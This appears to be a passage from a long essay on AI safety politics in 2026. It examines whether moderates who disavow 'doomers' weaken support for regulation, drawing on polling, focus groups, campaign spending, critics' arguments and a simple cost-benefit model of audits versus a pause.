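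LeCun returned to the subject in a Fortune interview published in October 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also rejected Amodei's attempts to distance himself from Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has given much of its attention to AI risk. Amodei says he is not an adherent. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, but this shows whom Amodei knows, not what he believes. According to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, LeCun also called Amodei "honest" in the interview, which credits him with sincerity but not moderation.

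Amodei's milder warnings have not softened LeCun's criticism of him. In April 2026 they clashed over Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. LeCun called his comments "wrong, destructive, and dangerous", according to Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing* (2026). LeCun is also a competitor, since he now runs a company betting on a different kind of AI.

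David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council. In August 2025 he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. He has since dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). But when Amodei asked the industry to pace itself in September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He objected to their seeking special treatment from regulators, but the voluntary agreement he suggested is close to what the radical flank wants governments to impose.

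*The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) describes a quarrel between Amodei and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had already called doomers "a cult" and regulation of AI the foundation of a new totalitarianism. Andreessen argued that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. Amodei replied on stage that a brain is "just math" too, and also said that the models of the day were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. Andreessen's insults predate most of Amodei's disclaimers, so they are weak evidence of how Andreessen hears them.

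Jensen Huang argues against the proposal without attacking Amodei. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2026, Amodei said that when one car maker's brakes fail, every car maker should check its own. Huang, speaking soon afterwards, told companies to run as fast as they can. He said they needed no new regulations and should hold back products until they were sure of them, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*. A disclaimer can do little to persuade an opponent like Huang, because his objection doesn't depend on Amodei's estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

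None of the people quoted above accepts Amodei's picture of himself as standing between two extremes, and commentators further from the industry are blunter. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* puts Amodei and Altman in one camp with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article treats it as suspicious that Amodei did not condemn Coxon. This suggests that a condemnation might have eased the author's suspicion, although an author who already suspects a cartel could just as easily have dismissed it as insincere.

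Opponents can easily leave a disclaimer out of a quotation or summary, and they have good reason to. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* starts by warning against doomerism. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, omits this warning from his summary of the essay and picks out AI that exterminates humanity and "mirror life", dangerous organisms that AI might help people create. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports a similar complaint from Amodei, who says that social media clips make his statements sound gloomier than they are in order to get clicks.

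### "Doomer" as a campaign word

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump had labelled the AI safety community "doomers". These American political committees, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, accused the community of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The community includes people who ask for audits as well as people who ask for a halt.

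The largest of these committees is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave $50 million. The group says it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races.

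UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays a count by CNBC of what each side had reported by 20 October 2026:

| | Leading the Future's network | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primary elections | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | about $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Of which on Alex Bores, a primary candidate in New York | $8.3 million against him | about $15 million for him |

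Bores wrote a state law of the sort moderates ask for, and the network spent nearly a third of its primary money trying to defeat him. He lost 39% to 35%, although his supporters spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so neither the money nor the messages can easily explain the result. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two main networks' total spending on Bores a little lower, at $21.3 million.

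The industry's committees then became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI they never asked for. In November, the network lost most of the competitive races it entered, and 56% of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Several candidates backed by the other side also lost. These results suggest that attacks on the safety community did not turn voters in general against regulating AI, but nobody measured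 how hearing the word "doomer" affected people's opinions.

Some people in AI safety think opponents are deliberately lumping the two groups together. In *AI #189*, thezvi describes personal attacks on anybody linked to "any form of AI safety", meant to create negative polarisation, in which people reject an idea because they dislike those who hold it. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the attacks, but concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI. Both writers are targets of the attacks, so their account of the motive needs some caution, but the super PACs' wording is consistent with it.

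OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also used the label when he blamed incendiary talk by "doomers" for the attack on Altman's house, the Inquirer reported.

### Hype, distraction and regulatory capture

Opponents who accept that Amodei is no fanatic can still accuse him of commercial motives. In his October 2026 essay, Alexander sorts the accusations into three kinds. The first is that the warnings are hype, because a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The investor Michael Burry called the warnings useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sold shares to the public. The second is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The Dossier predicts that smaller firms will face impossible compliance costs. According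 to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun worries more about capture than about extinction.

Alexander says all three stories are clearly false, and he gives three reasons:

- Experts with no stake in the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites Grace's survey, Hinton and Bengio, and people who gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.
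- The leaders held these views before they had companies to protect. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology at all, he took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about strategy for dealing with superintelligence. At OpenAI in 2017, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how they could raise more money.
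- Such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

LeCun unintentionally gave a reason to doubt that the warnings are hype when he told Fortune that warning about AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. People who call the warnings hype can answer that Anthropic reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public, so the warnings can't have hurt it badly.

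The evidence from 2013 and 2017 strongly supports sincerity, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drink and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. A company can have both moral and commercial motives. Whether a rule protects big companies depends on what it requires and whom it covers, not on the motives of the people who proposed it.

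The rules Anthropic has supported are mixed evidence of regulatory capture. The disclosure laws it backed exempt smaller companies, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush small rivals. Amodei said in August 2026 that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He conceded that AI concentrates power, but attributed this to the cost of building the best models, not to regulation. He also supports a body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, and specific rules for the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight rules would mainly affect Anthropic's competitors, so the worry about capture is more reasonable there.

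In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. thezvi, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, but weaker. The usual suspicion is that Anthropic wants strict rules that only rich companies can afford. A weak bill supports a different suspicion of self-interest, because it would spare Anthropic along with everybody else. Brockman faces a related charge that his money helped elect opponents of federal safety rules while OpenAI's executives were asking for them. OpenAI says his donation was personal.

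### Boosters and doomers as one camp

Some critics want much more regulation but still reject the distinction between moderates and doomers. Prospect, a British magazine, argued after Coxon's resignation that boosters and doomers are closer than they look because both proclaim "the technology's awesome power". It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that news coverage treats people inside the industry as the experts and sceptics as a separate category. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warned in the magazine that building rules around "a future fantasy" would distract from who holds power now.

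Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing harms that are already happening. She adds that this talk came just as bipartisan opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made much the same argument to the Associated Press, citing military AI, which already helps to kill people.

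Amodei probably makes things worse with this audience when he shows that he isn't a doomer by describing the diseases AI will cure, because to Prospect that is another claim about awesome power. Giving a lower probability of extinction wouldn't help either, because these critics object to discussing the future on the industry's terms. The distraction charge is weaker as an argument about policy, since a law requiring companies to report incidents could cover both a hacked hospital and a rogue agent.

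### What the Engagious focus groups heard

The most detailed recent evidence on how ordinary Americans react comes from a message-testing firm. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like. The final script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It moved on to OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, then to future catastrophes, and finished with six measures:

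- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories would have to report incidents of concern.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this is true of the wider public, moderates who play down the danger to win public support for incident reporting don't need to, because they already have it. The result isn't very surprising, since someone who is angry about a data centre or worried about China can back several of these measures without thinking about extinction. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more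 regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that the government would enforce the rules competently.

The script in the same round used warnings from company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei to persuade people that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious then rewrote the script for August, replacing the three executives with the story of Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, and says that what had looked like fearmongering now looked real. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because Engagious had admitted in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction.

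Other changes had smaller effects. People didn't believe that AI was making them dumber, though they worried about children. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, especially with liberals. Conservatives cared more than liberals about China getting hold of chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is more than many moderates ask for.

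Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against regulation, and it did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, long life, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an infinitely patient tutor for children. Moderates who lead with benefits should find this discouraging. Amodei seems to agree. He wrote in August that people would probably dismiss an advertisement saying AI will cure cancer and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

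Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, what the scores were or who paid. Focus groups are small and aren't chosen to represent the country, and their members influence one another. Several parts of the script changed between rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the Hugging Face story alone. The participants heard a version of that story written to alarm them, and Engagious mentions no reply to it, such as LeCun's view that the agents did what people had asked of them in a badly designed test. The July result shows that conservatives responded poorly to executives' warnings, but because no one in the script said "I am not a doomer", it can't show whether a disclaimer would have helped.

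### Extinction and milder messages in polls

Researchers have also compared messages about extinction with messages about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction is a poor way to mobilise the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, misjudge exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with the end of humanity. The themes of jobs and children stood out, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. One participant in the discussion of *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post about what AI safety can learn from climate campaigns, said Seismic's research had found that extinction was the worst-performing frame in almost every demographic group.

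The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a think tank and campaign agency, and wanted to know what would get people to act. Their result supports talking about something other than extinction, as some campaigners already do, but not giving a lower estimate of the risk, which still leaves the listener thinking about extinction. The 2026 forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar recommendation and points to more than 800 American community groups organising against data centres.

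British research by the consultancy Teneo gives a different ranking. *Persuasion with precision* found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried politicians and the public more than jobs did. The rankings may not conflict much, since "safety" can include a scam phone call, and losing control of AI is less remote than everyone dying. Small differences in wording decide which worry ranks highest, so the evidence does not support advice to drop the subject of catastrophe entirely.

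Polls on the source of the message are less ambiguous. In Verasight's June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% thought the main purpose of the companies' own proposals for regulation was to protect the public. This fits the conservatives' indifference to Altman and Amodei in July, and it suggests that the public would distrust an executive's reassurance as much as an executive's warning. A moderate who doesn't work for a laboratory might do better, but these polls included no question about one.

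The public also seems less put off by strong demands than moderates tend to assume. SafeToSay, which collects research on AI messages, reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters for the Future of Life Institute in which statements favouring safety beat statements favouring innovation by at least five to one on every question. The institute campaigns for strict limits, so the poll's wording matters. In a survey by CNBC, which has less of a stake, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted them to carry on. That pause is milder than the halt Yudkowsky wants, and people often agree with pollsters about things they have barely considered. But if half of voters already find a pause reasonable, moderates won't gain much with those voters by looking less extreme than the people who ask for one.

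## How distancing can concede ground

A disclaimer that gains moderates nothing might still hurt them, because it also affects how listeners see the people it rejects. Several critics of Amodei argue that distancing weakens the case for safeguards, including the ones moderates want. Together they describe a sequence in which distancing confirms a hostile label, makes the stronger position look unreasonable, shifts the burden of proof onto people who warn of danger, and leaves fewer measures under discussion. Nobody has measured this directly for AI, so most of the evidence is examples and comparisons with other fields.

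### Confirming the label

Someone who says "I am not a doomer" denies belonging to a group but accepts that the group exists and that nobody should want to be in it. Others can then apply the word to anyone, including people the speaker agrees with.

On 26 January 2026, the day Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, applied the essay's advice to avoid doomerism to members of Congress who had asked him about entire jobs disappearing. Amodei repeats his forecast of heavy job losses in the same essay. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, also criticised proposals in Utah and Washington state to make AI companion apps remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. He listed these notices and "revenue-based hurdles" as untested or imprecise laws, and hoped to leave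 behind an era of "doomer-driven reactionary laws". The hourly notices have nothing to do with extinction, and the two laws Amodei supported use a revenue threshold to spare small companies.

Frazier prefers light regulation and would probably have opposed these laws anyway, so Amodei's essay may not have changed his mind. But it gave him a respected source for the word "doomerism", which he then used against measures far milder than a halt.

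Greenblatt objects that Amodei conflates the idea that the risk is very high with the existence of sensationalists who believe it. Some people who think the risk is low are sensationalists too, and Amodei would not like that held against his own view. He does say that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, but he doesn't mention that some of them think the danger is much greater than he implies. These include Greenblatt and, by Greenblatt's account, members of Anthropic's own alignment team.

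Moderates may not be strengthening the "doomer" label much by distancing themselves from it, though. Stewart told Shapira that he dislikes the word but sympathises with journalists who need a short name for the group, and he thinks fighting it is probably hopeless. Shapira isn't sure the word does any harm. He says that when he mentions AI killing everybody to people with no technical background, about three-quarters of them nod along. This is only his impression, but it fits the polls in which voters accept strong demands more readily than moderates expect.

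### Turning the cautious into the fringe

A radical flank can make another position look moderate. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen describes the reverse, which he calls the reasonable moderate effect. Someone who wants to discredit one side of a two-sided debate can introduce a new position in the middle, so that the side they dislike becomes the radical one and drops out of the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as respectable.

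He illustrates it with a group exploring a cave where stones have begun to fall. The reckless members want to go deeper because the greatest riches are always at the bottom. Others want to leave at once, since nobody has proper equipment and the group's own digging is weakening the cave. The moderates propose helmets and a gradual descent, and warn against letting the "cave doomers" distract everyone from the treasure. They add that the cave will collapse anyway if one person keeps chipping at the walls. When a big rock comes down, it might be a good moment to turn back, but the moderates use it to persuade the reckless to put on helmets.

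Lermen wrote the story so that leaving is the right choice. If the cave were mostly sound, the moderates would be the sensible ones. But his point about how positions affect one another doesn't depend on who is right, and there is some evidence for it in consumer research. In the early 1990s, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, and the choices split evenly. When they added a third, much more expensive camera, 22% chose the cheapest and 57% chose the one now in the middle. Although they added an option at the end of the range and Lermen's moderate adds one in the middle, in both cases people avoid what has come to look like an extreme.

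A middle position also attracts people from the reckless side, and Lermen's explorers do end up wearing helmets. Whether moderates help or harm therefore depends on where their supporters come from. Soares reported in 2025 that members of Congress who privately praised his book would not endorse it publicly, so moderates in Washington had few open supporters of a halt to draw away. They could draw away more among voters, many of whom already support a pause.

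In his review of Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of treating the two sides as equally wrong when they are not. He links to a summary of the essay, viewed three million times, that presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Mowshowitz assumes that the risk is very high, which is the point in dispute. But an opinion is not more likely to be true just because it falls between two others.

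Amodei also puts at the far end a position more extreme than the one his critics hold. Stewart gives an overall chance of 60 to 90% that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, or 75% if he has to choose one number. If somebody built such a system tomorrow with current methods, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%. Most of his optimism comes from the hope that nobody will. He told Shapira that if he thought doom was inevitable he would relax, because there would be no point in trying to prevent it. He accepts that telling people nothing can be done might be self-fulfilling, but says he and his colleagues don't tell them that. He thinks the useful question is whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course.

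### Moving the burden of proof

A government can require the people who build something to prove that it is safe, or require critics to prove that it is dangerous. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a medicine, but a software company can usually sell a program until somebody shows that it does harm. Duncan Sabien, writing while he worked at MIRI, found it very strange that people expect critics of AI to make an airtight case that it is dangerous, but don't expect its builders to make one that building it is a good idea. He would prefer even an equal split of the burden of proof.

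Stewart's complaint that Amodei has reversed the burden of proof rests partly on Anthropic's own words, which Mowshowitz reproduces. In 2023 Anthropic said that signs of a pessimistic scenario, one in which advanced AI is extremely hard to make safe, might be sudden and hard to spot, so the company should assume it might be in one until it had enough evidence that it was not. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than exists today. A lack of evidence, which was a reason for caution in the 2023 statement, had become a reason to wait.

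The first statement, though, is about how Anthropic should behave, while the second is mostly about what governments should force on everyone. A person can hold themselves to a stricter standard than they would impose on others, and Amodei makes this distinction when he calls voluntary action by companies "a no-brainer". The distinction matters less if the company doesn't keep to its own standard. Bensinger complains that Anthropic has abandoned core safety commitments and let the public think that its safety policy was binding.

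Requiring proof of danger before acting means treating the probability of catastrophe as zero until someone shows otherwise. The alternative is to act on the best available estimate and revise it. The disclosure laws Amodei supports would produce better evidence, and he accepts in a footnote that an honest search might find a lack of danger. But he doesn't say which findings would justify stronger rules. Without a standard agreed in advance, opponents can call each new finding insufficient.

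Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems begin to do AI research, many years of progress could happen within one year. Test results from present models might then provide little evidence about the systems that matter most. He also thinks Amodei implies that Anthropic has the problem under control. Greenblatt would expect about a 20% chance of an AI takeover even if Anthropic were three months ahead of everyone else and used the lead for safety. Another reader of the essay did not get the impression that Anthropic had the problem under control, and pointed out that Amodei calls legislation the only solution.

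Bensinger proposes a different test of candour, based on what a company usually says, with most weight on the statements it tries hardest to publicise. Amodei gave his 25% estimate when an interviewer asked for it, and Anthropic has never put a comparable warning at the top of its website. By that measure the public hears much more reassurance than alarm. Nobody seems to have counted the two kinds of statement, though it would be fairly easy to do.

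### Leaving fewer measures in discussion

Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that small requests undermine large warnings. His main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature instead weakened the bill, which he already thought was weak.

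Soares noticed that politicians who opposed AI regulation were not arguing about extinction. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China". J.D. Vance said it would entrench the industry's dominant companies. Soares concludes that they saw an ordinary industry and an ordinary attempt to capture its regulator. He asks why a bill's authors would want annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die. Listeners notice the mismatch between the danger and the request, and suspect another motive.

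A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. His description of the bill is also rather thin. Besides safety plans, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to pay for yearly outside audits and to be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has no audit or shutdown requirement. This supports the friend's view, at least about what a governor will sign.

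Soares's better evidence is a story about how badly advisers can misjudge what a politician is ready to hear. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds about AI. The boldest of them suggested that future systems might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping everybody out, perhaps starting within three years.

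He also describes the response to advance copies of his book. Of seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and cold emails to celebrities mostly got no reply. Praising a book also commits someone to much less than voting for a law does. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements had slightly changed their view of what people would accept, but they still weren't sure the bill should have been bolder. Frankness may have worked in 2025 because of events after 2023.

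Climate research offers more controlled evidence that a mild measure can reduce support for a stronger one. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants were less likely to support a carbon tax if researchers had introduced them to a "nudge" that enrols households in green energy unless they opt out. The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve or how the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Participants who learned how little the nudge would achieve were no less likely to support it.

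If the same is true of AI, moderates can ask for incident reporting without weakening the case for anything stronger, as long as they say plainly that reporting would remove only a small part of the risk. Amodei partly does this when he calls limited rules a start and says stronger ones may follow. But Mowshowitz points out that Amodei never discusses building the capacity to slow down later, such as ways to check that everyone is complying. Building that capacity would cost far less than a pause and would be useful even if the pause never came.

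Amodei rules out a pause partly because he sees no way to enforce an agreement with authoritarian states. Greenblatt thinks that enforcement is possible but political will is missing. One of his simpler ideas is for each side to destroy a large fraction of its computing power. Bensinger says that Amodei's pessimism about China looks much more self-fulfilling than pessimism about AI, because governments will not try to negotiate an agreement that experts have told them is impossible. He describes a ban as hard but perhaps achievable.

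### The case for restraint

The first argument for distancing is that policies that depend on alarm lose support when the alarm fades. Amodei thinks the sensational claims of 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable, so he wants arguments and rules that could survive a change in public mood. He says Anthropic made the same cautious, evidence-based case when worrying about AI was popular and when it was not.

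Some evidence supports him. SB 1047 failed, but the milder SB 53 became law while the federal government was hostile to AI regulation. The American safety institute survived a change of president by concentrating on security and taking a new name. But limited measures can also be fragile. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers of the most powerful models share their test results with the government, was hardly extreme. Trump still revoked it on his first day back in office, though it might have lasted longer as a law.

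Some of Amodei's critics concede parts of his argument. Mowshowitz says that the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause was a mistake, and that several proposed bills would have covered models too small to be worth regulating. He agrees that governments should nearly always intervene as surgically as possible, as long as they do enough to solve the problem. But he objects that Anthropic has used the same principle against bills that were already surgical, including SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill, but after the legislature made some of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

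Moderates may also reach people the radical flank can't. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Stewart told Shapira that the essay's effect would depend mostly on its broadest message, that AI is getting more powerful and this could end badly. He agrees with that message. If he is right about the effect, most readers will come away more worried and will hardly remember the paragraph about doomerism.

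Alexander says he often meets people who were put off by MIRI but took AI risk seriously after reading him. He suspects that Amodei's writing sometimes seems inconsistent because Amodei is trying both to convey a serious danger and to show that he isn't one of the MIRI people. Shlegeris doubts that this is Amodei's main problem. He says most of the people Amodei wants to persuade have never heard of MIRI and resist because catastrophe within a few years sounds implausible to them, which a disclaimer about MIRI wouldn't change.

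### What caused the backlash

Mowshowitz instead attributes the backlash in those years mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, who he thinks were more sensational than the people they attacked. His example is Andreessen, who has called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", the legendary substance that turns base metal into gold. He also thinks the passage of time contributed, because nobody had died yet and people took that as a sign that the warnings were overblown.

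If Amodei is right, moderates have a reason to keep the radical flank at a distance. If Mowshowitz is right, softening the message gains them little, because companies object to the cost of rules and not to the tone of the people proposing them. The two accounts make different predictions:

| What to check | If sensational claims caused the backlash | If economic interests caused it |
|---|---|---|
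| When politicians turned | Soon after the most alarming statements | After bills that would cost companies money, as lobbying grew |
| Who turned | Voters as well as politicians | Politicians, while voters stayed worried |
| Which bills met most resistance | Those whose sponsors talked about extinction, even if they cost little | Those that cost most, however calmly their sponsors talked |
| What opponents complained about | Cults, science fiction and panic | China, growth and the cost of compliance |
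| What happened to rules unrelated to extinction | Opponents mostly left them alone | Opponents attacked them too |

The existing evidence favours Mowshowitz on most rows. Voters are still worried, as Amodei himself observes, though he adds that their concern has not yet changed policy. The industry's super PACs spent heavily against Bores, whose law was moderate. The 2025 proposal to stop states regulating AI for ten years would have affected laws unrelated to extinction, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The remarks that Soares collected from Cruz and Vance were about China and competition, although two quotations are a tiny sample and he chose them to support his argument.

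The timing is less clear. The loudest warnings came in the spring of 2023, and governments responded that autumn with Biden's order, an international summit in Britain and the first safety institutes. The turn against regulation came later. But Andreessen was already calling doomers a cult in June 2023, a week after laboratory leaders signed the statement on extinction. Such a quick reaction fits Amodei's account, except that Andreessen was reacting to a sober statement that Amodei had signed.

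Amodei also gives an economic explanation near the end of his essay, writing that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and so "even the simplest measures" struggle to overcome the politics around it. This is close to Mowshowitz's view, but it fits poorly with the opening, where Amodei blames off-putting language. The two causes could also have worked together, since companies would have lobbied against costly rules anyway and the wilder claims gave them something to quote. Stewart adds that Amodei now supplies such material himself, because warning of a backlash while calling other people "quasi-religious" makes a backlash against them more likely.

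An experiment could separate the effect of a sponsor's tone from the effect of a bill's cost. Researchers could show each legislative staffer one of four descriptions of a bill, varying whether it is cheap or expensive for companies and whether its sponsor is calm or warns of extinction. If Amodei is right, the alarming sponsor should lose support even for the cheap bill. If Mowshowitz is right, the cost should matter much more than the sponsor's tone. To test whether the same was true of the actual backlash, researchers could count the arguments that opponents made in hearings between 2023 and 2026 and compare their dates with lobbying records.

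### Which measures a modest estimate puts at stake

Even if distancing does make listeners think the risk is smaller, this matters only for measures that a smaller risk no longer justifies. A simple rule says that a measure is worth its cost, C, if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the measure would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Take L as 1,000, and suppose that an outside audit removes a tenth of the risk and costs 0.5, while a long pause removes half of it and costs 40. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the expected benefit of each measure.

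| Probability of catastrophe | Audit (cost 0.5) | Pause (cost 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, worth it | 250, worth it |
| 10% | 10, worth it | 50, worth it |
| 1% | 1, worth it | 5, not worth it |

A measure breaks even when p = C / (r × L), which is 0.5% for the audit and 8% for the pause. If a moderate argues a listener down from 50% to 10%, both measures are still worthwhile. If the listener goes from 10% to 5%, the audit is still worthwhile but the pause is not. Several published estimates are above the pause's break-even point, including Amodei's 25% and the researchers' 10% median from 2024, but the researchers' 5% median from 2023 is below it. A measure of intermediate strength, such as a licence that removes a fifth of the risk at a cost of 6, would break even at 3%.

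The same figures explain Soares's complaint about small requests. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the pause has a net benefit of 210 and the audit only 49.5, so someone who claims to believe 50% but asks only for an audit will seem either insincere or resigned to getting very little. At 10%, the net benefits are almost equal, at 10 and 9.5, so a moderate with that estimate can honestly prefer the audit.

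Getting the audit first also reduces what the pause can add. If the audit cuts a 10% risk to 9%, the pause is worth 45 and still passes, but if the audit cut the risk by 30%, to 7%, the pause would be worth only 35 and would fail. A mild measure can rightly replace a strong one if it is effective enough. The climate experiments point to the danger that people will mistake a weak measure for a very effective one.

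Amodei doesn't need a low estimate to oppose a pause. He argues that other companies and authoritarian states would carry on, which is a claim about r. If a pause would remove only 5% of the risk, it would not be justified at any probability of catastrophe below 80%. He could therefore repeat his 25% estimate in every speech and still reject a pause without contradicting himself. Giving the number would also let listeners see that he disagrees with the radical flank about both how likely disaster is and whether a pause would work.

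The size of L matters too, since the pause would pass even at 1% if the loss were more than 8,000. Some analysts think that governments give catastrophes far too little weight. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, without any special concern for people in the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further. It models a planner who acts for everyone's benefit and can pay to remove the danger in a world where nobody can stop AI development. At risks of about 1%, in line with LeCun's low estimates, the planner would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year. That result depends on assumptions about growth and on the planner being able to buy complete safety, which nobody can currently offer.

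On these numbers, a modest estimate still strongly supports cheap measures such as incident reporting, published safety plans and audits, but it weakens the case for expensive ones such as strict licensing, limits on training and a pause. The cheap measures are in danger only when listeners treat the risk as practically zero. A disclaimer that lowers someone's estimate from 25% to 10% won't have that effect, but persuading them to ignore the danger until it is proven would.

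## Whether distancing splits the allies behind safeguards

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both vote for a cheap audit, even if they dislike each other or describe the danger differently. Distancing breaks their alliance only if it stops them from signing the same statements, lobbying for the same bills, sharing money or otherwise acting together. A moderate who calls doomers quasi-religious but lobbies alongside them for incident reporting is still an ally.

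Two groups may fail to act together because they disagree about the size of the risk or about what to ask for, or because one doesn't want to be seen with the other. Only the last reason is clearly an effect of distancing. Lists of signatures show which kinds of request people from both groups supported, but not their motives.

### Three public statements

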